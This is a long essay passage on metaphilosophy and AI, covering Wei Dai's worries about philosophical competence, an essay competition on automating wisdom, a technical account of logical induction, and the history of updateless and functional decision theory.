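Dai replied to the post by comparing the formal models people have for mathematics, science and philosophy. Mathematics has logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction. He considers these very far from perfect but sees nothing remotely like them for philosophy. He thinks this is because people understand the nature of mathematics and science much better than that of philosophy, and that this understanding also lets them make faster progress in those fields and build AIs that are better at them. He asked why, if philosophy is just another science, our understanding of it lags so far behind.

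The comparison shows a real difference, but it doesn't show that formal models cause progress. Mathematicians proved theorems long before logicians defined proof, and physicists discovered relativity and quantum mechanics before Solomonoff formalized induction. Scientists had a good informal understanding of measurement and controlled experiments long before they had a formal model, and that informal understanding is probably what helped them.

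Some formal models have also helped AI more than others. Developers can use logic directly, because a program can check a machine's proof and reward the machine if the proof is correct. They can't run Solomonoff induction, a formal model of inductive reasoning, and for science they rely on experiments and other test results. Philosophy, like mathematics, has few experiments to rely on, so a formal model would be more useful there than in physics.

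A defender of Williamson could say that Solomonoff induction already covers philosophy if philosophers also look for simple theories that fit the evidence, but this requires specifying what the evidence is. If it consists of people's judgements about cases, Solomonoff induction will predict their future judgements. For example, it might predict that philosophers will still disagree about Newcomb's problem in fifty years, which would not help anyone decide whether to take one box or two.

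Another explanation for the missing model is that philosophy is just thinking, and nobody has a formal model of thinking in general. The commenter who proposed this started from Descartes' "I think, therefore I am" and concluded that a formal account of philosophy has to wait for progress on consciousness. That requirement seems too strict, because logicians described what makes a proof valid without explaining what it is like to understand one.

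### Whether people can be bad at philosophy

In July 2026 Dai argued in *The Long (Self-)Correction* that humans are too flawed to build very powerful AI safely and need a long time to correct themselves. One of the eight flaws he listed is that people are bad at philosophy and badly calibrated about how bad they are. Another is that they don't understand the nature of philosophy, so they don't know how to fix many of the other flaws even in principle.

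The philosopher Toby Ord, who proposed the long reflection, was very sympathetic but not fully convinced. He said he didn't quite know what it would mean for humans to be bad at philosophy. A chess player is bad compared with the people or programs that beat her, but nobody has met a better philosopher than the best humans, and philosophy has no score to compare.

Part of Dai's complaint is meaningful without either. Suppose half of all philosophers are 90% sure that the chooser in Newcomb's problem should take one box, and the other half are 90% sure that she should take both. If only one answer is correct, half of them are wrong despite their 90% confidence, so we can tell that they are overconfident without knowing which answer is correct. If Gloor is right and the two camps are answering different questions, their mistake is instead to think that they disagree. This test for overconfidence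 can't detect an error that everyone shares.

Ord is optimistic because people have made moral and philosophical progress over three thousand years, often in difficult circumstances and with few people free to think about these questions. He expects them to succeed if they avoid the traps and have enough time, ideally thousands of years. Dai bases his hope on the same progress, although he calls it mysterious. If nobody understands how it happens, nobody can be sure which conditions it depends on. That gives Dai a reason to study it and both of them a reason not to disturb it.

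Another commenter thought that morality began as a set of rules that helped tribes survive, and that the search for a correct moral theory is misguided. They wanted Dai to name the specific questions people must answer before doing anything irreversible, and expected a much shorter list that would be easier to debate. Such a list would make the research easier to define, but people would draw it up using the same judgement that Dai distrusts, and could leave out a question because nobody has yet noticed that it matters.

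### How much people have tried

In 2023 Dai reported that he had listened to every recent podcast he could find on AI risk, and that nobody had mentioned metaphilosophy or the philosophical competence of AI. He described four people he knew. One expected the first advanced AI to help create uploads, who could then handle the philosophy. Another had an idea for making AIs philosophically competent but was too busy to write it up. A third kept the subject in the back of their mind while working on other things. The fourth thought it important and neglected but considered themselves better suited to intent alignment.

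Leahy considered metaphilosophy important but less urgent than regulation and technical safety, because he expected everyone to die without very rapid progress on those two. He wanted legal limits on the computing power used to train AI, partly to gain time for problems like metaphilosophy. Dai worried that a pause in AI development would end as soon as someone seemed to have solved alignment, and that the sooner this happened, the less time there would be for other problems.

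Someone else thought metaphilosophy needed results to attract people. They said theoretical alignment research had grown around a steady stream of partial results, while Dai had published no comparable series on metaphilosophy. A former philosophy graduate student guessed that a few hundred people a year follow Dai's path from one foundational question to the next and end up writing for philosophy journals. Academic philosophy does not always reward self-criticism. One professor's cynical theory was that authors should leave out flaws they find in their own arguments, because a reviewer who spots a flaw may recommend publication so they can publish a reply.

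The size of the field also depends on what people call it. One commenter pointed out that people who do similar work may call it metacognition or theory formation, especially if they dislike academic philosophy.

In 2024 Owen Cotton-Barratt announced $25,000 in prizes on behalf of himself and AI Impacts in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. He described the area as poorly understood and neglected. He defined philosophy roughly as trying to find answers by thinking when they can't be observed, and wisdom as thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors.

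The competition drew 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. Dai was due to be a judge but withdrew because of timing. The other judges divided $20,000 among four top entries and gave ten others $500 each.

Rudolf Laine won $7,000 for essays on wisdom. He distinguished searching for a solution on the spot from applying the stored results of past experience, as when a chess player recognises a position instead of calculating moves. He argued that much of wisdom is stored in this way and becomes less useful when the world changes quickly. David Manley, a philosopher on the panel, objected that people who blindly copy old customs also rely on stored results, and argued that wise people know when to trust those results.

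Ruthenis won $6,000 for his definition of philosophical reasoning as the search for good concepts. Manley thought it captured one thing philosophers do, but that other theorists do it too. For example, physicists who debate whether strings are fundamental are also choosing concepts.

Chris Leong, who won $4,000, compared four ways of making AI wise: training it to imitate wise people, training it on human demonstrations and feedback, working out the principles of wisdom first, and showing decision-makers a large collection of wise sayings. He originally argued for imitation. Gabriel Recchia received $3,000 for proposing datasets to train skills such as detecting errors and misleading statements.

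Some of the smaller prizes went to practical tools. Richard Yetter Chappell proposed an AI-made map of the philosophical literature that would show which objections nobody has answered, and Maximilian Noichl built a prototype that mapped some of the literature on the philosophy of AI. Oscar Delaney questioned the aim of the competition, arguing that wise intuitions are hard to justify and that developers should prefer AIs whose reasoning people can check.

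The judges did not conclude that a general theory was close. Bradford Saad, another philosopher, became more confident that big-picture insights about automating philosophy are extremely difficult to find, but more optimistic about narrower work. He hoped that senior philosophers such as Williamson would work with AI researchers on the big picture. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, wanted work that clarified concepts, reasoned carefully and connected with experiments or working systems. He thought the average essay did between one and one and a half of these three things.

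The entries show that people can do useful work on AI and philosophy without agreeing on what philosophy is, roughly as Kosoy would predict, but a few months of essay writing can't show whether a problem is soluble. Leong planned a follow-up project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. In 2026 Forethought interviewed Dai about, among other things, "illegible problems", which are very important problems that almost nobody notices. He has told philosophers that trying to solve such problems directly is very hard and probably not the best use of their time, and that they could instead make the problems clear to AI researchers and decision-makers.

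### Which objections count against the problem itself

Leahy's demand for feedback, Kosoy's preference for a theory of agents and the argument from urgency are all reasons to work on something else first. Someone who accepted all three and spent the next ten years on companies, mathematics or regulation would still need to know how to judge a machine's philosophical arguments when people began to rely on them. The view that philosophers borrow rules from elsewhere is itself a rough theory of the kind Dai is looking for, so it is not an objection to starting.

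Other objections, if right, would remove part of the problem. If confusing questions share nothing except the lack of a method, nobody will find a single theory of philosophical reasoning. If there is no correct way to do philosophy, a theory could describe the methods people endorse but could not show that those methods are right. If Gloor is right, people should stop researching some of Dai's questions and decide them instead. If philosophy is an ordinary science, whatever makes AI reliable in all the other sciences should also work for philosophy, so philosophy may not need its own theory.

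Nobody has established any of these claims. Each is about what philosophy is, so settling it would require some metaphilosophy, though a few well-chosen cases might be enough without a general theory.

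## Logical induction as a model of reasoning without observations

Proof covers conclusions that people can establish for certain, and Solomonoff induction covers predictions that observations can test. Philosophers mostly work with uncertain opinions that fit neither description, which they revise by thinking. Mathematicians do the same with conjectures they can't yet prove, and logical induction is a formal theory of this kind of reasoning.

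The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Nobody has proved it, but Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs lie within some fixed distance of each other. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) recall that Zhang's result tempted them to raise their confidence in the conjecture. They ask how much they should have raised it, and the usual theory of probability doesn't provide an answer.

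### Why ordinary probability assumes too much

By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because in logic an implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So anyone who obeys the laws must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The laws therefore don't allow someone who understands pi but hasn't calculated the digit to be unsure of it.

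Thinking can't reveal how a hidden coin landed, so a person has to look, and Bayes' theorem then determines how to revise her beliefs. She has nothing to look at in the case of the digit, but thinking can and should change her mind. The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950. Later proposals let people ignore an implication until somebody has proved it, which leaves open what they should believe in the meantime.

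The Dutch book argument for the laws of probability has the same flaw. Suppose a woman gives a 10% chance to the digit being a 7 and sells, for ten cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. A bookmaker who has calculated that the digit is a 7 buys the ticket and is certain to gain ninety cents. By the traditional standard she is irrational, although all she lacks is computing time. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the standard so that a reasoner is irrational only if a bookmaker with limited computing power could win unlimited money from it while risking a limited amount.

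### The market and its traders

The model has three parts. The first is a deductive process, a program that lists more proved statements each day and never removes one. On day n, for example, it might list every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The second is a market, which gives each statement a price between 0 and 1 every day. A share in a statement is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.40 represents a probability of 40%. The third is a set of traders. Each is a program that buys and sells shares based on the prices, and its running time on day n can't grow faster than some fixed power of n.

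The value of a trader's holdings depends on which statements are true, and most statements have not yet been proved or disproved. The definition therefore uses the value of the holdings under every way of labelling statements true or false that fits what the deductive process has listed so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market that no efficient trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

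Suppose a market prices a provable statement at 40 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof arrives on day 100, the trader has spent 40 dollars, the most it could have lost, on shares now worth 100 dollars. Each further share adds 60 cents of profit, so the trader exploits the market.

A market could avoid that mistake by copying the list of proofs. But suppose the market has to price a long series of theorems, one new theorem each day, with longer and longer proofs, and it keeps pricing them at 0.40. A trader buys a share in one of them for 40 cents, waits for the proof, collects a dollar and then buys a share in a later one. The trader never risks more than the first 40 cents. After ten proofs it is 6 dollars ahead, and its gains have no limit if the market keeps making the mistake. A logical inductor can therefore make this mistake only finitely many times. From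 some day on, it has to price each new theorem close to 1 before the proof arrives.

The trader doesn't have to know that the statements are theorems, because the criterion covers every efficient strategy, including the one that happens to buy the right shares. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with G. H. Hardy's trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced formulas without rigorous proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy had reason to believe the next one.

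A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, paying 5 dollars in total. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, the shares are worth at least 10 dollars under every remaining labelling, although the trader will never learn which of the two statements is true.

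### How the algorithm sets prices

No actual people trade in this market. A single program simulates the traders and finds prices that none of them can exploit, in the following steps:

1. List all the efficient traders and bring one more into the market each day.
2. Give every trader a budget and scale down any order that could lose more than the budget. Since nobody knows how large a budget a successful trader needs, include a copy of each trader for every whole number of dollars.
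3. Combine the copies into one large trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The large trader can then never lose more than 2 dollars, and it exploits the market if any of the original traders would.
4. Each day, choose prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

The last step applies Brouwer's fixed point theorem to a rule that raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping prices between 0 and 1. The theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. For example, if a trader buys 0.7 − p shares at price p, and so sells when p is above 0.7, the unchanged price is 0.7, where the trader doesn't trade. If a trader buys at every price, the only unchanged price is 1, where buying can't make a profit. The program searches for prices close enough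 to the unchanged ones that the large trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which adds up to at most a dollar in total.

Brouwer's theorem applies only if orders change gradually as prices change. Consider the statement "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". At 40 cents it is true and everyone should buy, while at 60 cents it is false and everyone should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. The definition therefore rules out abrupt switches. The price then settles so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

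### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists, and that every logical inductor has many attractive properties. For example, the price of every statement converges. If a price kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.50, a trader could earn at least ten cents each time by buying low and selling high.

The prices are also coherent in the limit. The prices of theorems converge to 1 and those of refutable statements to 0. If one statement provably implies another, the first ends up with a price no higher than the second's. The prices satisfy many such relationships long before the inductor can determine which statements are true. For example, if a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, the prices of the three possible outputs soon add up to about 1.

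When a logical inductor finds no better pattern, it relies on frequencies. If no efficient method predicts very distant digits of pi, it learns to assign a probability of about 0.10 to "this digit is a 7", and changes that probability to 0 or 1 once the digit has been calculated.

The prices of statements that the axioms can neither prove nor refute end up strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of such a statement sank towards 0, a trader could buy one share for less than 50 cents, another for less than 25 cents, and so on, without ever spending more than a dollar. Since no proof will ever refute the statement, some labelling would always make each of those shares worth a dollar, so the trader's possible gains would be unlimited. One statement that the axioms of arithmetic can neither prove nor refute is that they never lead to a contradiction. A logical inductor becomes confident that any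 particular search for a contradiction will fail, but never becomes certain that there is none.

The last group of theorems concerns trust in later beliefs. A logical inductor learns to set today's price of a statement near the price it expects to give later. Today's price conditional on the later price being above 0.95 is also about 0.95 or more. The guarantee has an exception for self-referential statements like the one about 50 cents, where a high later price can be a reason to think the statement is false.

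### Choosing between intuitive standards

The history of logical induction also bears on how people solve confusing questions. Garrabrant and colleagues say that it was unclear what would count as a satisfactory theory of uncertainty about mathematics, so researchers had collected properties that, intuitively, a good reasoner should have. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen of these. They built two into their theory, that a computer can calculate the probabilities and that nobody can exploit them in practice, and derived ten others. This is good evidence that the theory captures something real, much as agreement between different definitions of computation was evidence that those definitions did.

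But the seventeen properties can't all hold at once. One of them is that a reasoner's confidence in a universal claim should approach certainty as the reasoner checks more and more cases. No computable method can combine this with coherence in the limit, so logical induction drops the requirement about universal claims.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows how severe the conflict is. The philosopher Hilary Putnam asked for a logic of inductive reasoning with a language rich enough for science and probabilities that people can work with. The paper studies a well-known framework in which a sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 exactly when it is true. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of arithmetical truths, so no formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities, and no program can compute them. The paper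 then bases probability on what the axioms can prove instead of on what is true, which makes the probabilities definable but still not computable.

Logical induction avoids the difficulty because each day's prices are computable but the limits they converge to are not. A logical inductor is therefore like the trial-and-error procedures that Putnam described in 1965, which may keep changing their answers. The lesson for a theory of philosophical reasoning is that sensible standards can be impossible to meet together. A proof can show which ones conflict, but here people still had to decide which one to drop.

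### What happens when no proof arrives

Logical induction handles mathematics well because the deductive process eventually settles many of the questions, which lets traders profit from bad prices. Many philosophical questions have no such process. Suppose someone adds "insects matter morally" to the language of arithmetic as a new basic statement. The axioms don't mention insects, so the deductive process will never prove or refute it. Its price will converge to something strictly between 0 and 1, but the logical induction criterion doesn't determine what. If one logical inductor's price converges to 0.7, swapping the statement with its negation in every price and every order gives another whose price converges to 0.3. The second is also a logical inductor, because reversing the swap would turn any trader that exploited it into one that exploited the first.

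Logical consistency still constrains the prices. Suppose a market prices "suffering matters wherever it occurs" at 0.9, "insects suffer" at 0.8 and "the suffering of insects matters" at 0.3. The first two statements together imply the third. A trader can sell one share in each premise and buy one in the conclusion, for a net 1.40 dollars. If both premises are true, the trader pays out 2 dollars and collects 1 on the conclusion. Otherwise the trader pays out at most 1 dollar. The trader therefore keeps at least 40 cents in every case, so these prices can't last.

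This is a reasonable model of what philosophers do when they show people that their opinions conflict. But the market can remove the conflict by raising the conclusion's probability to 0.7, lowering the probabilities of the premises, or doing some of each. Like logic, the criterion doesn't determine which.

To get more guidance, one could replace proofs with considered judgement. Formally, a deductive process is just a growing list of statements that a program can produce. The list could contain whatever a panel of philosophers accepts after long reflection, and traders would then profit by predicting what the panel will accept. This assumes that the panel eventually judges enough questions and that its verdicts improve with reflection. If a fluent AI can persuade the panel of false claims, the most successful traders will be those that predict which false claims it will accept.

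It also assumes that the panel never changes its mind. Statements stay on the list, but philosophers do reverse themselves, as many did about knowledge after Gettier. If the panel accepted a statement one year and its negation the next, no labelling would fit the list any more. Exploitation is defined by what a trader's holdings are worth under the labellings that fit, so with none left, every market would count as a logical inductor. Someone could avoid this by listing dated reports, such as "the panel accepted this in 2040", which later verdicts don't contradict. But the market would then be forecasting the panel's opinions, and nothing would settle whether those opinions are right.

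Another substitute, which needs no panel, is the market's own later prices. The proof that prices converge uses them, because its trader profits by reselling, without waiting for the claim to be proved. Later prices can therefore stop a market from wavering forever, but they can't show that it has settled in the right place. The market that converges to 0.7 on insects and its mirror image that converges to 0.3 both satisfy the theorems about trust in later beliefs, so anyone who relies on later prices still has to assume that reflection tends towards the truth.

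In logical induction, a trader's gains add to its budget and its losses reduce it, so a trader that has done well on provable statements can place larger orders on unprovable ones. This resembles Shulman's plan for choosing which AIs to trust on philosophy and has the same weakness, since success at arithmetic doesn't show who is right about philosophical questions.

### Limits of the theory

Even in mathematics, the guarantees hold only in the long run. A logical inductor with all its prices set to zero on day 23 would still be a logical inductor, because the definition allows any finite number of bad days. So the theory can't justify a particular price on a particular day, which is what someone making a decision needs. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the theory also lacks upper limits on what a reasoner with bounded computing power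 could achieve, and useful estimates of how much computation a given task requires.

The algorithm is far too slow to use. It finds each day's prices by trying candidate lists one at a time, checking each against every combination of true and false for the statements under consideration. Fifty statements have more than a thousand trillion combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They add that it doesn't decide what to think about, whereas a philosopher has limited time and must choose her questions carefully.

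The theory also starts from statements in a formal language. "Insects matter morally" can be entered as a single symbol, but the market then treats it like any other symbol that the axioms leave open. For the price to reflect what the claim means, people would have to add axioms that connect the symbol to pain, interests and obligations, and working out those connections is a large part of moral philosophy. The market also can't price a theory that its language can't express.

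The theory is nevertheless still discussed in the field. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, presents it as one answer to a problem with programs that read each other's code and cooperate only if they can prove that the other will cooperate. If such a program doesn't find a proof in the time allowed, it has no way to act on a high probability that the other will cooperate.

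### From beliefs to decisions

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, report that logical induction fails as a theory of choice if an agent simply estimates the value of each option with a logical inductor's prices and takes the best one. The failure is related to the difficulty of saying what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. The approach can work if the agent sometimes acts at random, but they don't think rationality should require that, so they define a rational agent directly.

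Their agent faces a series of decisions. In each one, it picks an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given. It also has a set of hypotheses, programs that recommend an option and predict its reward. The agent is rational if it meets two conditions. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the predictions.

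Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a known sum, which alternates between 0.6 and 0.3, or a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of pi is 1 and 0 otherwise. Traditional decision theory recommends calculating the digit, which may be impossible. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and predicts exactly that payoff. Its predictions are always right, so the agent's estimates can't stay below the known sum. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and predicts slightly less than 0.5. If nobody can predict the digits efficiently, the bet pays more than that on average, so the estimates can't stay below 0.5 either. Since the agent mustn't overestimate its payoffs, it has to earn 0.6 in one round and an average of 0.5 in the next. It therefore learns to take the known sum when it is 0.6 and the bet when it is 0.3.

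Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among hypotheses. In each round, hypotheses recommend actions and bid the reward they predict. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that bids 0.9 and receives 0.5 loses 0.4 each time and soon can't afford to win. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, whose total grows without limit over time, so that it can bid again.

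The theory also covers choices whose payoffs depend on predictions of the agent. Suppose one option pays 0.5 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program picks the certain option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice, and would then see that it should make the other one. The bounded agent learns to take the 0.5. It also learns to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, because that pays more. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Two bounded agents can learn to cooperate in this game, but they can also end up barely better off than if they had betrayed each other.

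These results don't settle the argument about Newcomb's problem. People who would take both boxes agree that those who take one end up richer, but deny that this makes taking one box rational. Oesterheld and colleagues judge hypotheses by the rewards the agent actually receives, which is the standard in dispute. Their agent also needs a reward after each decision, just as the market needs proofs, and no reward shows whether a policy on insects was right.

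One of their theorems shows that, under mild conditions, an agent that meets their standard for all hypotheses computable within some time limit can't itself run within that limit, though it needs only slightly more time. People assessing philosophy written by a much more capable AI would have less computation than the AI, and this theory doesn't guarantee that they could tell which of its promises to believe.

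## Decision theory since 2009 as a test case of philosophical progress

An agent that learns from its rewards will learn to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, but philosophers disagree about whether rewards are the right standard. Since 2009, people concerned with AI have tried to get past disagreements like this by designing new theories of rational choice. They did much of the work in public on LessWrong, so outsiders can follow how they got from puzzles to theories. Dai was one of them until he mostly gave up decision theory for metaphilosophy. We can ask whether their work was progress and which of its steps a general method of doing philosophy could have produced.

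### Two theories of choice

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time. Evidential decision theory recommends the option that a person would be happiest to learn she had taken, so it treats her choice as evidence about what the predictor foresaw:

- Taking only the closed box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Taking both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory recommends the option with the best effects. Here that means taking both boxes for the extra $1,000, because nothing the chooser does now can change what the predictor has put in the closed box. Joyce (2009) writes in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* that agents should promote good outcomes even when their actions indicate bad outcomes that they do not cause.

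Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, pair this case with one in which evidential theory looks worse. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives them cancer. A woman values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000. If learning that she smokes would raise her probability of cancer by ten percentage points, this counts as a loss of $100,000 under evidential theory, so she should not smoke. Under causal theory she should smoke, because refraining cannot remove a lesion.

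Defenders of evidential theory reply that a woman who notices that she craves a cigarette already has the bad news, so she learns nothing further by lighting one. But according to Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent who follows the version of the theory that relies on this reply also takes both boxes.

Yudkowsky had earlier illustrated the difference between the cases with an example in which a follower of causal decision theory is offered two binding contracts. One, signed before the predictor acts, commits her to taking a single box. The other, signed before any cancer spreads, commits her never to smoke. She will sign the first because it causes the predictor to fill the box, and refuse the second because it does nothing for her health. So even by her own standards, a person can have reason to be a one-boxer and no reason to be a non-smoker.

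### Counterfactual mugging

According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced a harder problem on 19 March 2009. A reliable predictor, which writers on LessWrong call Omega, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks a man for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives him $10,000 only if it predicts that he would have paid after heads. The coin lands heads, Omega explains the setup, and the man has to decide whether to hand over the money.

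Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Omega doesn't have to be very reliable, because the policy is worth adopting if it raises the man's chance of the reward after tails by more than one percentage point. But after heads, paying costs him $100 and brings him nothing.

Unlike the chooser in Newcomb's problem, who doesn't know what the closed box contains, the man already knows how the coin landed. Paying would therefore not be evidence of a good outcome, so evidential theory, like causal theory, implies that he should refuse. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on LessWrong, describes both theories as inconsistent over time, because their followers would have agreed to pay if someone had asked them beforehand.

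A homeowner whose house doesn't burn down has still paid for her insurance, and few people think she was foolish. But she signed a contract, while the man promised Omega nothing. The new theories and their critics disagree mainly about whether he should act as if he had promised.

### Updateless decision theory

Five months later Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Yudkowsky had an unpublished theory of his own, and since Dai saw little hope that it would appear soon, he tried to combine ideas from the forum with some of his own. He asked readers to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and receives an input, X, which contains all its memories and sensory data. It has to return some output, Y. Updateless decision theory (UDT), as people later named his proposal, works roughly as follows:

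1. Keep a list of programs, each of which might be the whole physical world. Give each one a probability, and give each way it could run a value.
2. When input X arrives, consider every possible output Y.
3. For each Y, estimate how every program on the list would run if S returned Y on input X.
4. Return the Y with the highest expected value.

The theory is called "updateless" because the probabilities in the first step never change. Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the AI begins with $100. If it pays, it ends with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 either way. So it pays, even when its input shows that the coin landed heads.

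The output of an agent that never updates can still depend on its input. Dai's second example is an urn with five red and five white balls, from which someone draws balls one at a time without replacement. The AI has to predict each colour and scores points for accuracy. If the first ball is red, the best output is a probability of 4/9 that the next is red, as Bayes' theorem requires. Ordinary updating and Dai's procedure give different outputs only when the agent's output after one observation affects what happens in cases where it observes something else.

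The first version had a bug, which Dai corrected in February 2010. Suppose two copies of an agent, both running program S, wake in rooms numbered 1 and 2, and each presses a red or a blue button. Both get a prize if they press different colours. The copy in room 1 asks what would happen if S answered "red" on input 1. That depends on what S answers on input 2, which the other copy is still working out in the same way, so both may press red.

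The corrected version chooses a complete plan before it looks at the input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it as a formula. Let f be a plan that assigns an output to every possible input, E a possible history of the world, U(E) its value, and M(f, E) the probability of that history if the agent adopts f. The agent finds the plan f* with the highest total

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

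and then, when X arrives, returns f*(X). The two copies now compare four plans. "Red in room 1, blue in room 2" and its reverse are equally good, and because both copies break the tie in the same way, they carry out the same plan and win.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted one rule that takes a single box and also smokes. According to functional decision theory (FDT), a person should regard her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. The function may be running in more than one place. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the calculators' displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function. A good predictor's forecast depends in this way on the function that the chooser is about to run.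 The procedure is:

1. Build a model of the world that includes the agent's decision function and everything that depends on its output.
2. For each available action, suppose that the function returns this action for the present observation.
3. Change whatever depends on that output, including predictions and the choices of exact copies, and hold everything else fixed.
4. Take the action with the highest expected value.

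In Newcomb's problem, the prediction changes along with the choice, so the agent compares $990,000 with $11,000 and takes one box. In the smoking case, the lesion isn't computing anything, so smoking doesn't change the probability of cancer, and the agent smokes.

UDT and FDT are closely related. A UDT agent looks for calls to its own code inside programs that might be the world, while an FDT agent works with a model of what depends on what. In its corrected form, UDT chooses a whole plan. The published form of FDT chooses one action, although Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that chooses plans. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who has worked on both, describes FDT as an umbrella term left vague partly on purpose, and UDT as a more concrete illustration.

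Like UDT, FDT takes into account possibilities that the agent's observations have ruled out. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer with a program that will publish a secret and cost the victim $1,000,000 unless the victim pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts the program, which sends the victim a letter, only after predicting that the victim will pay. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment from 0.09% of people who would refuse. Someone who would refuse then loses $900 on average, while someone who would pay always gets the letter and loses $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter. If the error rate were 0.2%, refusing would cost $2,000 on average and the agent would pay.

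### Which steps a method could repeat

Dai turned from puzzles about copying and forgetting to decision theory because John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had given him the idea that probability comes from decision theory. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a 2010 LessWrong post, connects the puzzles to the theory. When Sleeping Beauty wakes, she can act as if there were no fact about whether it is Monday or Tuesday, because she is choosing for both awakenings at once. She can then decide how to bet without first settling the probability of heads. *Anthropic Decision Theory*, a later technical report, applies the same approach to other puzzles about observers.

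Computer science supplied another part. Programmers naturally think of an agent as code that other code can run. If several programs call the same subroutine, changing what it returns affects all of them. Predictors, copies and one's own awakenings on different days can then all be treated as running the same code, while philosophers who think of a choice as a single physical act have to treat them separately.

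A general method could probably have found the inconsistency that led to UDT. Given a theory of choice and a simple game, a program can calculate which plan the theory ranks highest before the game starts and which action it ranks highest at each later stage, then report every game in which the plan and the actions differ. A search through small games with one coin and one predictor would eventually reach counterfactual mugging. Dai's 2010 correction also looks like the result of a simple rule, which is to try changing the kind of thing the agent chooses. Demski describes a later version, UDT 2, in which the agent chooses among programs instead of plans.

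It is harder to see how a method would have decided what to do about the inconsistency. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some causal decision theorists accept that a rational person's plans and later choices can conflict, while others would have her sign contracts in advance. Dai instead changed the theory, because an AI that regrets its own way of deciding has an incentive to rewrite itself. This doesn't show that a human who keeps her $100 is making a mistake.

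These rules are also easy to find in hindsight. Someone following them in 2005 might have found many inconsistencies that led nowhere. The rules would be more impressive if they helped with a problem that is still open.

Several philosophers had similar ideas without Dai's background. Yudkowsky and Soares mention David Gauthier, Gary Drescher and Christopher Meacham, among others, and a referee added Justin Fisher. A reader later pointed out that John Leslie had argued in 1991 that someone who kills a bird with a stone ensures that a perfect clone does the same. Since people reached the idea from different directions, it is probably more than a quirk of one person's thinking. Computer science wasn't the only way to reach it, and UDT and FDT were less new than some of their supporters believed.

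### What academic critics rejected

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) explains why he did not accept functional decision theory (FDT) after reviewing a paper on it for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already gone through one round of revisions. He thought the paper made a significant point, but not clearly or accurately enough.

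Schwarz also thinks FDT is wrong. Suppose a person can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay. Under FDT she should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed, but she is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

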